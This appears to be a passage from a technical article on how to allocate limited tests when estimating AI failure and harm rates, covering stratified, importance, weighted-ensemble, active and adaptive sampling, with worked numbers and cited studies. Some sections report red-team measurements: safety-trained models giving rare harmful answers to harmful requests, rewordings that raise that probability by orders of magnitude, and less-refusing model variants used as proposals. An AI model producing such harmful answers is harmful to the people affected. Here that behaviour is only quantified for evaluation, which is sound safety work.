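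The error estimate can also be too low. The evaluator doesn't know the true σ and has to estimate it from the results, which, as Cochran notes, takes at least two tests in every region. When a region shows no failures, its estimated variance is zero. In this round, the evaluator would report a failure rate of 0.129% with a standard error of 0.04 percentage points, when the design's real standard error is 0.243 percentage points. The usual 95% interval would end at 0.21% and miss the true rate. About 87% of rounds with this allocation have no failures in A. To avoid false confidence, the evaluator can separately report the upper limit for a clean run, which is 2.1% for region A after 141 clean tests.

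### Unequal costs and uncertain budgets

When tests cost more in some regions than in others, the evaluator should compare regions by how much each dollar lowers the variance. If one test in a region costs c, then at the best allocation the gain per dollar, W²s²σ²/(n²c), is equal everywhere, so n is proportional to

W × s × σ / √c.

Suppose a test costs $1 in regions A, B and C and $100 in D. The allocation for harm in the table would then cost $16,652, including $14,800 for D. For the same money, the cost-adjusted rule buys 703 tests in A, 1,966 in B, 6,571 in C and 74 in D, and the standard error falls from 0.0090 to 0.0052. Halving the number of tests in D pays for about five times as many everywhere else. D still takes 44% of the money, because the square root in the rule only partly offsets the higher price. *agent-risk* (2026), on risk assessment for changes to AI agents, derives the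 same rule, in a limiting case, for deciding which unresolved test episodes to run.

Kadane considered what to do when the budget is uncertain. He was planning an audit of a government database and could guess which records would take longest to check, but his estimate of the total time could have been wrong by a factor of five. He therefore put the items in an ordered list, starting with one from each stratum. Each further item comes from the stratum where it lowers the variance most per unit of checking time. For a region that already has n tests, one more lowers the variance by W²s²σ²/(n(n + 1)). *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling* (Yu, Zhai and Sra, 2019) uses the same rule to find the best allocation in whole numbers.

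In the four-region example with equal costs, the first four tests go to A, B, C and D, and the next four go to C before B gets its second. The list is useful for agent evaluations whose cost per run is hard to predict, because the allocation is the best available whenever the money runs out. But an evaluator who decides to stop because of the results, such as after a string of passes, will bias the estimate.

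### When the variances are only guesses

Neyman allocation depends on σ, which evaluators don't know before testing. They can estimate it from early results, as adaptive testing does, or predict it from other information. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) took the second approach with image classifiers in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*. They used a model's confidence to predict which images it would classify correctly, then grouped images with similar predictions into ten strata.

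Neyman allocation is always at least as precise as allocation in proportion to size if it uses the true standard deviations, but Fogliato and colleagues found that it sometimes did worse than a plain random draw when it used predicted ones. In one dataset, it gave too few labels to images on which the classifier was nearly certain, although its accuracy on them varied considerably. They therefore advised always stratifying, but allocating in proportion to size unless the predictions were well calibrated, meaning that answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Stratifying in proportion to size made estimates about ten times as efficient on some tasks and gave no gain on others.

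*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to models that write free text. A smaller surrogate model answered every question ten times, and the researchers grouped answers with the same meaning. They used the sizes of these groups to calculate the *semantic entropy*, a measure of how much the answers disagree. It is zero if all ten answers have the same meaning and 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings. The researchers put questions with zero entropy in one stratum and divided the rest into four strata of equal size.

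To predict σ, the researchers calculated what fraction of the ten answers fell in the largest group, averaged this over each stratum to get a value q, and gave each stratum labels in proportion to

number of questions × (√(q(1 − q)) + 0.75).

The added 0.75 limits the surrogate's influence on sampling rates. The square root never exceeds 0.5, so the rate in one stratum can be at most 1.67 times that in another, however confident the surrogate's predictions are.

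They tested the method on four benchmarks with known answers, counting how many labels it needed to match the precision of a plain random draw:

| Benchmark | Surrogate and target model | Random draw | Stratified method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | Qwen-3.5 4B, 9B | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder reasoning) | Qwen-3.5 2B, 4B | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
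| MMBench (images and text) | Qwen-3-VL 2B, 4B | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving was 22.9%. To isolate the effect of the allocation, the researchers kept the same strata on MMLU-Redux and changed the allocation. The table shows the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between estimate and truth, as a percentage of the error of a random draw. Each figure is an average over five budgets, from 50 to 800 labels.

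| Allocation | Error relative to a random draw |
|---|---|
| Equal | 90.9% |
| In proportion to size | 91.4% |
| In proportion to the square root of size | 86.3% |
| Predicted from the surrogate | 83.7% |
| Neyman with the true σ (impossible in practice) | 82.8% |

Allocating labels by the surrogate's predictions achieved most of the possible gain over allocating them in proportion to region size. The smaller differences may be noise. With a budget of 100 labels, the predicted allocation did better than the theoretical optimum (80.7% versus 85.7%), which shows that individual figures can be off by several points.

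Relying more heavily on predictions can still increase error substantially. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic grader's scores in a version of the Neyman formula without the added constant to choose which answers people should check. Compared with proportional allocation in the same strata, this lowered the error for 13 of 19 question-answering systems, but the effect ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

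In the worst case, the grader gave one group of answers scores close to 1, although people approved only 77% of them. The scores implied almost no variation, so the formula cut that group's labels from 25 to 5. When the researchers made the grader's probabilities more extreme, the error rose in 26 of 27 comparisons, including eight on datasets of human preferences. Making the probabilities less extreme lowered the error in 20. The researchers recommend starting with proportional allocation.

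Neyman allocation sometimes improves little on proportional allocation. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions, using the model's stated confidence to form the strata. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation with the true σ. Equal allocation did badly because most answers fell into a few confidence levels, and it used many labels on the nearly empty ones.

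These experiments measured accuracy, where σ varies little. It is 0.3 for a model that is right 90% of the time and 0.5 for one that is right half the time. In the four-region example, σ varies nearly tenfold between regions and severity varies a hundredfold, so the advice to allocate in proportion to size needs adjusting. An evaluator who trusts the severities but can't estimate the failure probabilities can allocate in proportion to W × s, which gives 487, 432, 1,027 and 54 tests. The standard error of harm is then 0.0101, 12% above the best possible. In this example, nearly all of the improvement over testing in proportion to use comes from accounting for severity rather than from guessing the failure rates.

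Evaluators can also average the proportional and Neyman allocations. Statistics Canada's *Optimizing a mixed allocation* studies such averages, usually with equal weight on each allocation, and proves that precision changes little when the weights are close to the best ones.

### Drawing the boundaries

Good boundaries group inputs with similar failure probabilities. Suppose region C contains equal amounts of biology and chemistry, and the model fails on 4% of the biology inputs and none of the chemistry inputs. Splitting C by subject and testing both halves equally would lower the standard error of the harm estimate by less than 1%. If the evaluator also knew where the failures were and reallocated the tests accordingly, the standard error would fall by about 20%, to 0.0072, but chemistry would get no tests.

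Inputs can be divided by subject matter or by predicted risk. Fogliato and colleagues prove that, for proportional allocation with accurate predictions, the best strata are those within which the predictions are as similar as possible. In their experiments, this generally worked better than grouping images by visual features. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a replication study on language models for code, also examines several ways of forming strata from predicted risk. The predictions need not be accurate probabilities. Choi and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's stated confidence was miscalibrated but gave nearly unbiased estimates, because they used it only to sort the answers.

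When a machine grades every answer and people check a sample, the evaluator can correct the machine's average grade by the average difference between human and machine grades. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) shows that the strata should then group answers on which the machine makes similar errors, and that people should check more answers in the strata where those errors vary most. The correction may help little if the strata are already based on the machine's scores. With ten strata, Liu, Zou and colleagues found that even the best fixed linear correction within each stratum lowered the error by only 1% to 5.3%.

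Exactly where the boundaries fall seems to matter less. On MMLU-Redux, Liu, Liu and colleagues tried four ways of dividing the same entropy scores into five strata, and the average error stayed between 83.7% and 86.1% of the error from a random draw. Yu, Zhai and Sra conclude that finding the ideal boundaries from a confidence score is hard, and that equal-sized strata are the safest choice when the scores are unreliable.

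More strata can separate easy inputs from hard ones more finely, but each stratum then gets fewer tests. In the same MMLU-Redux experiment, the average error was 88.5% with two strata, 85.8% with three, 83.7% with five and 85.5% with eight. Liu, Zou and colleagues describe a dataset with four types of task, each divided into ten strata. With 100 labels, 30 of the 40 strata got only two labels each, and using five strata per type gave a lower error. Choi and colleagues avoided very small strata by merging neighbours until each contained at least 25 answers.

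Besides making the estimate of the total more precise, stratifying can give a result of known precision for one part of the population, which is Cochran's first reason for doing it. A developer may need a separate failure rate for long autonomous tasks even if merging them with another region would hardly change the estimate of total harm. The evaluator must use the same rule to sort the usage logs and the test prompts into regions. If a chemistry question from a coding tool falls in region B in the logs but region C in the test set, the usage shares for those regions will be multiplied by failure rates that describe a different set of inputs.

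## Importance sampling: testing where failure is likelier and reweighting

Stratified sampling gives every input in a region the same chance of selection. With importance sampling, the evaluator can vary that chance by input, draw likely failures far more often than they occur in real use, and then reweight the results to correct for this. When failures are very rare, this can cut the number of tests needed tenfold or more. But if the evaluator guesses badly where the failures are, reweighting can make the estimate worse than plain sampling, which draws inputs as often as they occur in real use.

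Plain sampling needs many tests when failures are rare. In the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) calculates that estimating a small probability p with a standard error of p/10 takes about 100/p draws. That is about 46,000 tests for the overall failure rate of 0.218% in the four-region example, and 100 billion for a failure rate of one in a billion.

### The estimator

Write r(x) for the probability of input x in real use, and let h(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it passes. The true failure rate is the sum of r(x) × h(x) over all inputs. The evaluator draws inputs from a different distribution, the proposal, which gives x the probability q(x). Multiplying and dividing by q(x) turns the failure rate into the sum of

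q(x) × [r(x)/q(x)] × h(x),

which is the average of [r(x)/q(x)] × h(x) over inputs drawn from the proposal. The ratio w = r(x)/q(x) is the importance weight. After n tests, the estimate is the sum of the weights of the tests that failed, divided by n.

Stratified sampling reweights tests in the same way. The allocation for harm gives region A 7% of the tests although it has 90% of the use, so each test there has a weight of about 12.8, compared with about 0.014 in region D.

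The estimate is unbiased if q(x) is above zero for every input that can occur in real use and cause a failure (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*). If the proposal never produces some of these inputs, the estimate is too low on average, and the evaluator may not be able to tell from the results. The proposal can leave out inputs that never cause a failure, but an evaluator rarely knows which those are.

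### The ideal proposal

The variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × [sum of r(x)² h(x)/q(x), minus the square of the true failure rate].

The variance of the estimate becomes very large if the proposal gives a tiny probability to an input that is common in real use and fails. The variance is lowest when q(x) is proportional to r(x) × h(x), so that the proposal draws only failures, in proportion to how often each occurs in real use. Every weight then equals the true failure rate, so a single test gives the exact answer.

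Owen calls this proposal "perfect, but unattainable". To draw from it, the evaluator would have to know which inputs fail, and would need the failure rate that the tests are meant to estimate to compute the weights. The formula is still useful because it shows that a good proposal draws common failures more often than rare ones. A collection of the most alarming prompts a red team can invent would therefore be a poor choice.

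If the system fails on an input only sometimes, the best proposal is proportional to r(x) times the square root of the failure probability. This is nearly Neyman allocation applied to single inputs instead of regions.

### A small case

Suppose that 5% of the requests in region C ask for laboratory procedures and fail 38.1% of the time, while the other 95% are general questions and fail 0.1% of the time. The region's failure probability is 0.05 × 0.381 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 2%, as before. An evaluator with 100 tests for the region considers three proposals:

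| Share of tests on procedures | Weight of a procedure request | Weight of a general question | Standard error (percentage points) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (real use) | 1 | 1 | 1.40 | 100 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.58 | 55 |
| 99% | 0.051 | 95 | 3.01 | 1.1 |

With the 50% proposal, about 19 of the 100 tests fail, nearly all of them procedure requests. The estimate is 19 × 0.1/100 = 1.9%. Plain sampling would need about 590 tests for the same precision. In about one round in twenty, a general question also fails, which adds 1.9 percentage points and doubles the estimate.

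The 99% proposal produces even more failures but has over twice the standard error of plain sampling. Almost every round gives an estimate close to 1.9%, but in about one round in a thousand, a general question fails and adds 95 percentage points to the estimate. An evaluator who runs a single round will almost certainly see a stable result and have no reason to suspect such a large standard error.

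### Effective sample size

The last column of the table shows a common warning sign for uneven weights. The *effective sample size* is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

It equals the number of tests when all weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single test has nearly all the weight.

Owen gives the example of a software project of ten tasks that takes 18 days on average, and estimates how often it would take more than 70. He first made all ten tasks four times as long on average, which produced plenty of late projects. But one of the 10,000 simulated projects had 43% of the total weight, and the effective sample size was 4.9. He then lengthened only the four tasks that determine the finishing date. With 200,000 simulations, he estimated the probability at 3.2 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 1% of that value. The variance was about 1,200 times lower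 than with plain sampling. A proposal for prompts should likewise change only the features that make failure more likely, because changing anything else makes the weights uneven without producing more failures.

The effective sample size is only a rough guide to precision. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) points out that the approximation behind it doesn't account for which quantity the evaluator is estimating. In the table, the 50% proposal has an effective sample size of 55 but estimates the failure rate as precisely as 590 plain tests. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) argues that the usual formula depends on so many assumptions that it is hard to consider it even a reasonable approximation.

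The effective sample size can also miss the problem it is meant to detect. With the 99% proposal, all 100 tests are procedure requests in about 37% of rounds. Their weights are identical, so the effective sample size is 100, its maximum. The average weight is a better check here, because it should be about 1 if the proposal covers all of real use, but it is 0.05 in these rounds.

Long tasks make the weights more uneven, and an agent may take hundreds of steps. When a proposal changes the probabilities at every step, the task's weight is the product of the weights for its steps. Delecki and colleagues, who study systems such as self-driving cars, note that the variance grows roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions. For example, if the steps are independent and each step's weight has a mean of 1 and a variance of only 0.05, then 100 steps reduce the effective sample size to about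 1/131 of the number of tests (1.05^100 ≈ 131).

### Sampling prompts and sampling answers

Whether a failure occurs in real use depends on which prompt the user writes and which answer the model gives. Importance sampling can change the distribution of either, but the weights are much harder to calculate for prompts because nobody knows the probability that a user will type a particular sentence. An evaluator can avoid this problem by changing only the shares of recognisable groups, as in the case above, or by drawing from a fixed pool of prompts. Anyone with full access to the model can calculate an answer's exact probability by multiplying the probabilities the model gave to each token.

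Sometimes the evaluator knows the weights only up to a constant factor, for instance that one prompt is three times as common as another. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n cancels the factor. The proposal then has to cover every input that occurs in real use, including those that never cause a failure, and Owen shows that the variance can no longer approach zero. For a rare failure, the best proposal for this estimator draws failures half the time.

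Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied rare prompts in a setting where the importance weights are exact. They tested methods for estimating how often a tiny language model, with one, two or four layers, would produce a particular token. They drew prompts from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or fragments of computer code. The models always chose their most probable next token, so only the prompt was random. The researchers measured the true probabilities, between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running about 4.3 billion random prompts. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

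Wu and Hilton compared two importance-sampling methods, which search for prompts that make the target token more likely, with methods that never need to find a failure. One importance-sampling method chooses each word of the prompt independently. The other changes the prompt one word at a time, so it can also find words that matter in combination. The more elaborate of the methods that don't need a failure splits the model's internal state on each random prompt into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them in every possible pair. From 65,536 prompts, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial states, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target token.

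Importance sampling and extrapolating from internal states both outperformed plain sampling, and importance sampling was generally the more accurate of the two. But importance sampling is likely to give an estimate of zero if the search finds no prompt that causes the failure. Extrapolation can still give a positive estimate in that case, though its accuracy depends on whether the two parts it treats as independent really are.

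### Rare harmful answers to one prompt

Many safety tests look at only one answer per prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this misses. The researchers gave 313 harmful requests from the safety benchmark StrongREJECT, without any tricks to get past safeguards, to five open models trained to refuse such requests. Each model answered every request once, always choosing its most probable next token, and then 10,000 more times with random sampling. An automatic judge scored the answers from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted those scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

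| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The difference between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B shows up after 10,000 tries but not after one. However, the second column is very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that this judge makes fewer such mistakes, at least on that model's answers.

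Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is too expensive for routine use, so the researchers used importance sampling over answers. They draw answers from a proposal, an altered version of the same model that refuses less often. The judge grades these answers, and the researchers calculate how probable each harmful one is under both versions. Its weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered model.

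Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each of those 200 is 2,000 times less probable under the original model. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 200 × (1/2,000)/1,000, or one in 10,000. With 1,000 answers from the original model, the evaluator would have only about a 10% chance of seeing any harmful answers.

A more heavily altered model produces more harmful answers, but they resemble the original model's answers less, so the weights become more uneven. The researchers therefore compared several versions on a tenth of the requests and chose the one closest to the ideal proposal. They used the original model for part of the generation, which kept the two distributions close and ensured the proposal could produce every answer the original could.

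The estimates generally agreed with those from plain sampling of 10,000 answers, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The researchers also tried it on two other faults, flattering the user and inventing facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. The method was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, with the largest gains where the fault was rarest.

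The researchers had no good reference for checking their estimates of the rarest failures. At a probability of one in 10,000, 10,000 plain answers contain only one harmful answer on average, and the comparison left out requests whose plain answers contained none. Some estimates are as low as five in a trillion, far too low to confirm by counting.

They also had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get past safeguards. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19%.

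The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so it is important to check it by direct sampling. For each request in a subset of 100, the researchers directly sampled 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the wording with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. A precise estimate for one prompt can therefore be a poor guide to how the model handles the same request when other users word it differently.

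To estimate risk in real use, an evaluator has to sample prompts as well as answers. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict how likely the other 70% were to include one above a given risk level. The predictions were accurate, but the random split put different wordings of the same requests in both groups, so this was an easier test than predicting risk for entirely new requests.

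The method requires access to the model's parameters, which outside evaluators often lack. The researchers tested it only on single exchanges with fairly small models that do not reason before answering. They describe how to extend it to longer conversations, but the importance weights would then multiply across turns and reduce the effective sample size, as in other long tasks.

### Shifting effort without a biased proposal

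The weighted ensemble method, from molecular simulation, leaves the model unaltered. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) applied it to language models. The original model writes many answers in parallel. At intervals, the method pauses them, makes extra copies of the partial answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, and drops some of the others. Each partial answer has a weight, and copying or dropping answers within a group leaves the group's total weight unchanged.

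Suppose there are 100 partial answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and four look risky. The risky group has a total weight of 0.04 and the other group 0.96. The method redraws 50 answers from each group, so each risky answer has a weight of 0.04/50 = 0.0008 and each of the others has a weight of 0.96/50 = 0.0192. The model then continues all 100. If ten risky answers and none of the others end in harm, the estimated probability of harm is 10 × 0.0008 = 0.8%.

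The estimate is unbiased however the evaluator forms the groups, but poor grouping can greatly increase its variance. With random grouping, 91% of runs found no failures. Grouping early drafts by the model's internal state and later ones by the judge's score worked best, because the first few words of an answer often give the judge little information.

One experiment estimated how often a very small story-writing model would turn the opening of a children's story into something toxic. The reference value, 1.24 in 100,000, came from about a million plain samples, only about 13 of which were toxic. Each method then used 14,336 generated stories per run. Over 40 runs, one version of the weighted ensemble averaged 1.25 in 100,000, compared with 1.67 for the method of Angell and colleagues. This difference is well within the noise, because estimates from single runs varied by more than the probability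 itself. The weighted ensemble's lower variance is better evidence in its favour, but the improvement was only equivalent to doubling the number of plain samples.

The researchers also tested requests from StrongREJECT on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows average estimates over five runs of 1,024 answers each:

| Type of request | Reference from 10,000 plain answers | Importance sampling with an altered model | Weighted ensemble |
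|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

The weighted ensemble was closer to the reference each time, but plain sampling would also do well on the first two rows. For disinformation, plain sampling with 1,024 answers would have a standard error of about 0.50 percentage points, and the weighted ensemble's estimates varied by 0.52. For illegal goods, where failures are ten times rarer, plain sampling's standard error would be 0.16 and the ensemble's estimates varied by 0.07, so the extra work starts to be worthwhile.

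Evaluators can also reuse the answers if they later broaden their definition of harm. In another story experiment, the researchers lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic, which raised the true probability of a toxic story from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. When the old samples were reused, importance sampling with an altered model gave an estimate 58% too low, because its proposal concentrated on the original kind of failure. The best weighted ensemble estimates were within about 2% of the true value.

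### Active testing

Grading a model's answers sometimes costs much more than running the model, as when experts must check each answer. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) starts with a fixed pool of inputs and chooses which ones to grade. A surrogate model predicts how likely the tested model is to be wrong on each input, and the method draws the next input with a probability proportional to that prediction. Ideally, this probability would again be proportional to the true error. When the researchers drew inputs this way using the correct answers, which would not be available in a real test, a single label was enough for an exact estimate.

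Drawing difficult inputs more often makes the model look worse than it is, so each result needs a debiasing weight. If the pool has N inputs, the budget allows M labels, and the evaluator draws the m-th input with probability q, its weight is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1].

If all N − m + 1 remaining inputs are equally likely to be drawn, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. An input with a smaller q has a weight above 1. The factor (N − M)/(N − m) accounts for drawing without replacement. When the evaluator grades the whole pool, this factor is zero, every weight is 1, and the estimate is the unweighted average.

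In tests with image classifiers, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random selection on the easier datasets and about half as many on a harder one. Using the tested model's own uncertainty as the surrogate sometimes did worse than random selection, because that uncertainty is low when the model is confidently wrong. On some images, this approach underestimated the true error by orders of magnitude. Using a group of separately trained models avoided most of these mistakes.

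In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the method's computation enough to make it practical for language models. Kossen and colleagues had earlier recommended retraining the surrogate after each new label, but Berrada and colleagues gave it a few labelled examples at the start and then left it unchanged. The surrogate could also be much smaller than the tested model. For text classification with Llama 2 models, the estimate's error was typically 25% to 50% lower than with random selection, with a median reduction of 32%.

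The evaluator can even use the surrogate to choose inputs without seeing the tested model's answers, and then needs to run the tested model only on those inputs. Berrada and colleagues also developed a way to estimate the error from a single run by repeatedly resampling the weighted results. Their 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time. In one case, active testing did poorly because many of the dataset's labels were wrong.

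The method did not carry over well to models that write free text. Liu, Liu and colleagues, whose stratified method is described in the previous section, first tried debiasing weights with two measures of the surrogate's uncertainty, one based on the probabilities of individual tokens and the other, semantic entropy, based on disagreement in meaning. With 100 labels, neither version beat random selection on any of the four benchmarks.

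They attribute this to inputs that the surrogate wrongly rates as easy. The method rarely selects these inputs, but gives them very large weights when it does. Suppose the pool has 1,000 inputs, the budget is 100 labels, and the first draw picks an input that was 100 times less likely to be chosen than under uniform sampling. Its weight is about 90, so if the model gets it wrong, this one answer adds about 90 percentage points to the estimated error rate. A better measure of uncertainty does not solve the problem as long as different questions are hard for the surrogate and the tested model.

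Different error measures may explain part of the disagreement with Berrada and colleagues. They reported the median squared error over many runs, which changes little if a few runs have very large errors. Liu, Liu and colleagues used the mean, which a few such runs can dominate. An evaluator who gets only one run should consider both measures.

Kossen and colleagues limit the weights by giving every input a minimum chance of selection. If that minimum is a tenth of the chance under uniform sampling, no weight can exceed 10. The stratified method of Liu, Liu and colleagues is much stricter. It limits the ratio between sampling rates to 1.67, so a question that the surrogate wrongly predicts to be easy cannot dominate the estimate.

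## Adaptive testing: moving the budget as results come in

Adaptive testing begins with a small pilot round and uses the results to decide where the remaining tests go. This makes the evaluation less dependent on the prior, because early results can reveal that the model fails more often in a region than the evaluator expected. But a pilot can easily miss rare failures, and an evaluator who treats the pilot's failure rates as the true rates can end up with a worse estimate than one who gave every region the same number of tests.

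### From the pilot to the last test

The evaluator first runs a few tests in every region. They use the results to update their estimates of how often the system fails in each region, work out where further tests would help most, and run the next batch there. That batch can be a single test or the whole remaining budget. The evaluator repeats these steps until the budget runs out or the estimate is precise enough.

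A larger pilot gives better information but leaves fewer tests to reallocate. Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, studies this trade-off for experiments that compare a treatment group with a control group, and recommends a pilot of roughly n^(2/3) observations out of a total of n. That is 100 out of 1,000 and about 160 out of 2,000, so the pilot grows with the experiment but takes up a smaller share of it. In the four-region example, a pilot of 160 tests allows 40 per region.

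### How a clean pilot locks a region out

Neyman allocation requires each region's standard deviation, σ = √(p(1 − p)), where p is the region's failure rate. The obvious estimate of σ uses the pilot's failure rate as p. If every pilot test in a region passes, the estimated σ is zero and the region gets no more tests. If that estimate is wrong, the error is permanent, because only further tests in the region could reveal it.

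| Region | Failure probability | Chance that 40 pilot tests all pass | Pilot tests needed for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary use | 0.1% | 96% | 2,995 |
| B: security-related coding | 1% | 67% | 299 |
| C: biology and chemistry | 2% | 45% | 149 |
| D: long autonomous tasks | 10% | 1.5% | 29 |

Region C accounts for two-thirds of all harm, but in 45% of pilots it would show no failures and so receive no further tests. The evaluator would then report zero failures in C with an estimated standard error of zero, and the total would look precise while omitting most of the harm.

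Lock-out also biases the estimate. When the pilot finds a failure in C, the region gets well over a thousand further tests, and its estimated failure rate comes out close to 2%. When the pilot finds none, the estimate stays at zero. The average estimate over many repetitions is about 1.1%. Under stratified sampling, a poor allocation only made the estimate less precise, because the evaluator fixed the number of tests before seeing any results. Under adaptive testing, further tests correct pilot estimates that were too high but not those that were zero.

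A larger pilot does not solve the problem when failures are this rare, because the numbers in the last column add up to 3,472, which is more than the whole budget.

Economists have found similar problems in field experiments. Cai and Rafi (2022) show in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* that Neyman allocation based on a small pilot can be less precise than an even split, even if the main round is very large. This can happen when outcomes vary about equally in each group, so there is little to gain from reallocating, or when a few extreme outcomes account for much of the variance, as with a harm score that is nearly always 0 and occasionally 100.

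Yamin simulated experiments based on four published field studies. With a pilot of 30, Neyman allocation had an infinite average loss of precision in six of nine settings, because some pilot results led it to assign no observations to a group in the main round. The loss from an even split never exceeded 5.6%.

The simplest protection is to add one imaginary failure and one imaginary pass to each region's pilot results, as with an earlier model's results. Suppose all 40 tests pass in each of A, B and C, and four of 40 fail in D. The estimated failure rates are 2.4% in the first three regions and 11.9% in D. Neyman allocation for harm gives the regions 472, 420, 997 and 111 tests, including the pilot. The standard error of harm is 0.0098, only 8% above the lowest possible, even though the pilot found no failures in C. This works well here because the usage shares and severities are correct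 and already direct most tests to C.

Yamin proposes a more cautious rule that moves away from an even split only as far as the pilot results justify. With two groups, it calculates a confidence interval for each group's σ and puts the midpoint into the Neyman formula. If 40 tests all pass, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 7.2%, so σ could be between 0 and 0.26, and the rule uses about 0.13. In the simulations, this rule's average loss never exceeded that of an even split by more than 0.09 percentage points. In an experiment with several strata and a pilot of 500, it achieved 47% of the possible improvement over an even split, compared with 31% for the ordinary Neyman formula.

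### Drawing the variance at random

Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, update the allocation after every test. They start from the rule behind Kadane's ordered list, which gives the next test to the region where it lowers the variance most. For a region that already has n tests, that gain is

W²s²σ²/(n(n + 1)),

where σ is the true standard deviation. A *greedy* rule uses the current estimate of σ instead. It can lock out a region whose first tests all pass, and it can also give far too many tests to a region whose first few results happen to vary a lot.

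TS-Neyman uses a randomly drawn variance for each region instead of the current estimate. It draws this value from the region's *posterior*, the probability distribution over the variance given the prior and the results so far. It calculates the gains as if the drawn values were correct, runs one test in the region with the largest gain, updates that region's posterior, and draws again. This technique, called Thompson sampling, dates from 1933.

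If an evaluator starts with no opinion about region C's failure probability and then runs 40 tests there without a failure, nine out of ten draws from the posterior will fall between 0.1% and 7%. Because C's severity is high, most of these draws give it the largest gain, so testing there continues. As tests accumulate, n(n + 1) grows and the gain falls, so more tests go to other regions. If all further tests in C pass, the draws move closer to zero and C gets fewer tests, but it never drops out completely.

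Morikawa and colleagues compared TS-Neyman with other methods on a simulated population of 100,000 items in five strata, whose error rates ranged from 2% in the largest to 35% in the smallest. They divided each method's mean squared error by that of an ideal allocation, which uses the true variances. With budgets from 100 to 2,000 tests, this ratio was between 0.99 and 1.14 for TS-Neyman and between 1.36 and 1.49 for equal allocation. It reached 38 for a two-stage rule, which runs a small pilot and then allocates the remaining tests by the estimated variances, and 79 for the greedy rule.

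They also tested the methods on real data, estimating how often a text classifier mislabels online comments from the CivilComments dataset. They formed five strata from the classifier's confidence. Its error rate was 31.2% in the least confident stratum and 2.1% in the most confident. The table gives the same ratio, averaged over 500 repetitions:

| Labels | Equal allocation | Two-stage rule | Greedy rule | TS-Neyman |
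|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.32 | 1.79 | 0.90 |
| 400 | 1.08 | 3.29 | 6.21 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.21 | 8.35 | 17.2 | 1.05 |
| 2,000 | 1.21 | 15.7 | 33.6 | 1.08 |

The ratio of 0.90 must be partly noise, since no method should beat the ideal allocation on average. The greedy rule compares worse with the ideal at larger budgets because its error hardly falls. From 100 to 2,000 labels, the ideal allocation's error falls about 20-fold, so the ratio of the greedy rule's error to the ideal's grows about 19-fold. With 2,000 labels, the greedy rule put 1,506 in the least confident stratum. The ideal number was 703, and TS-Neyman chose 695.

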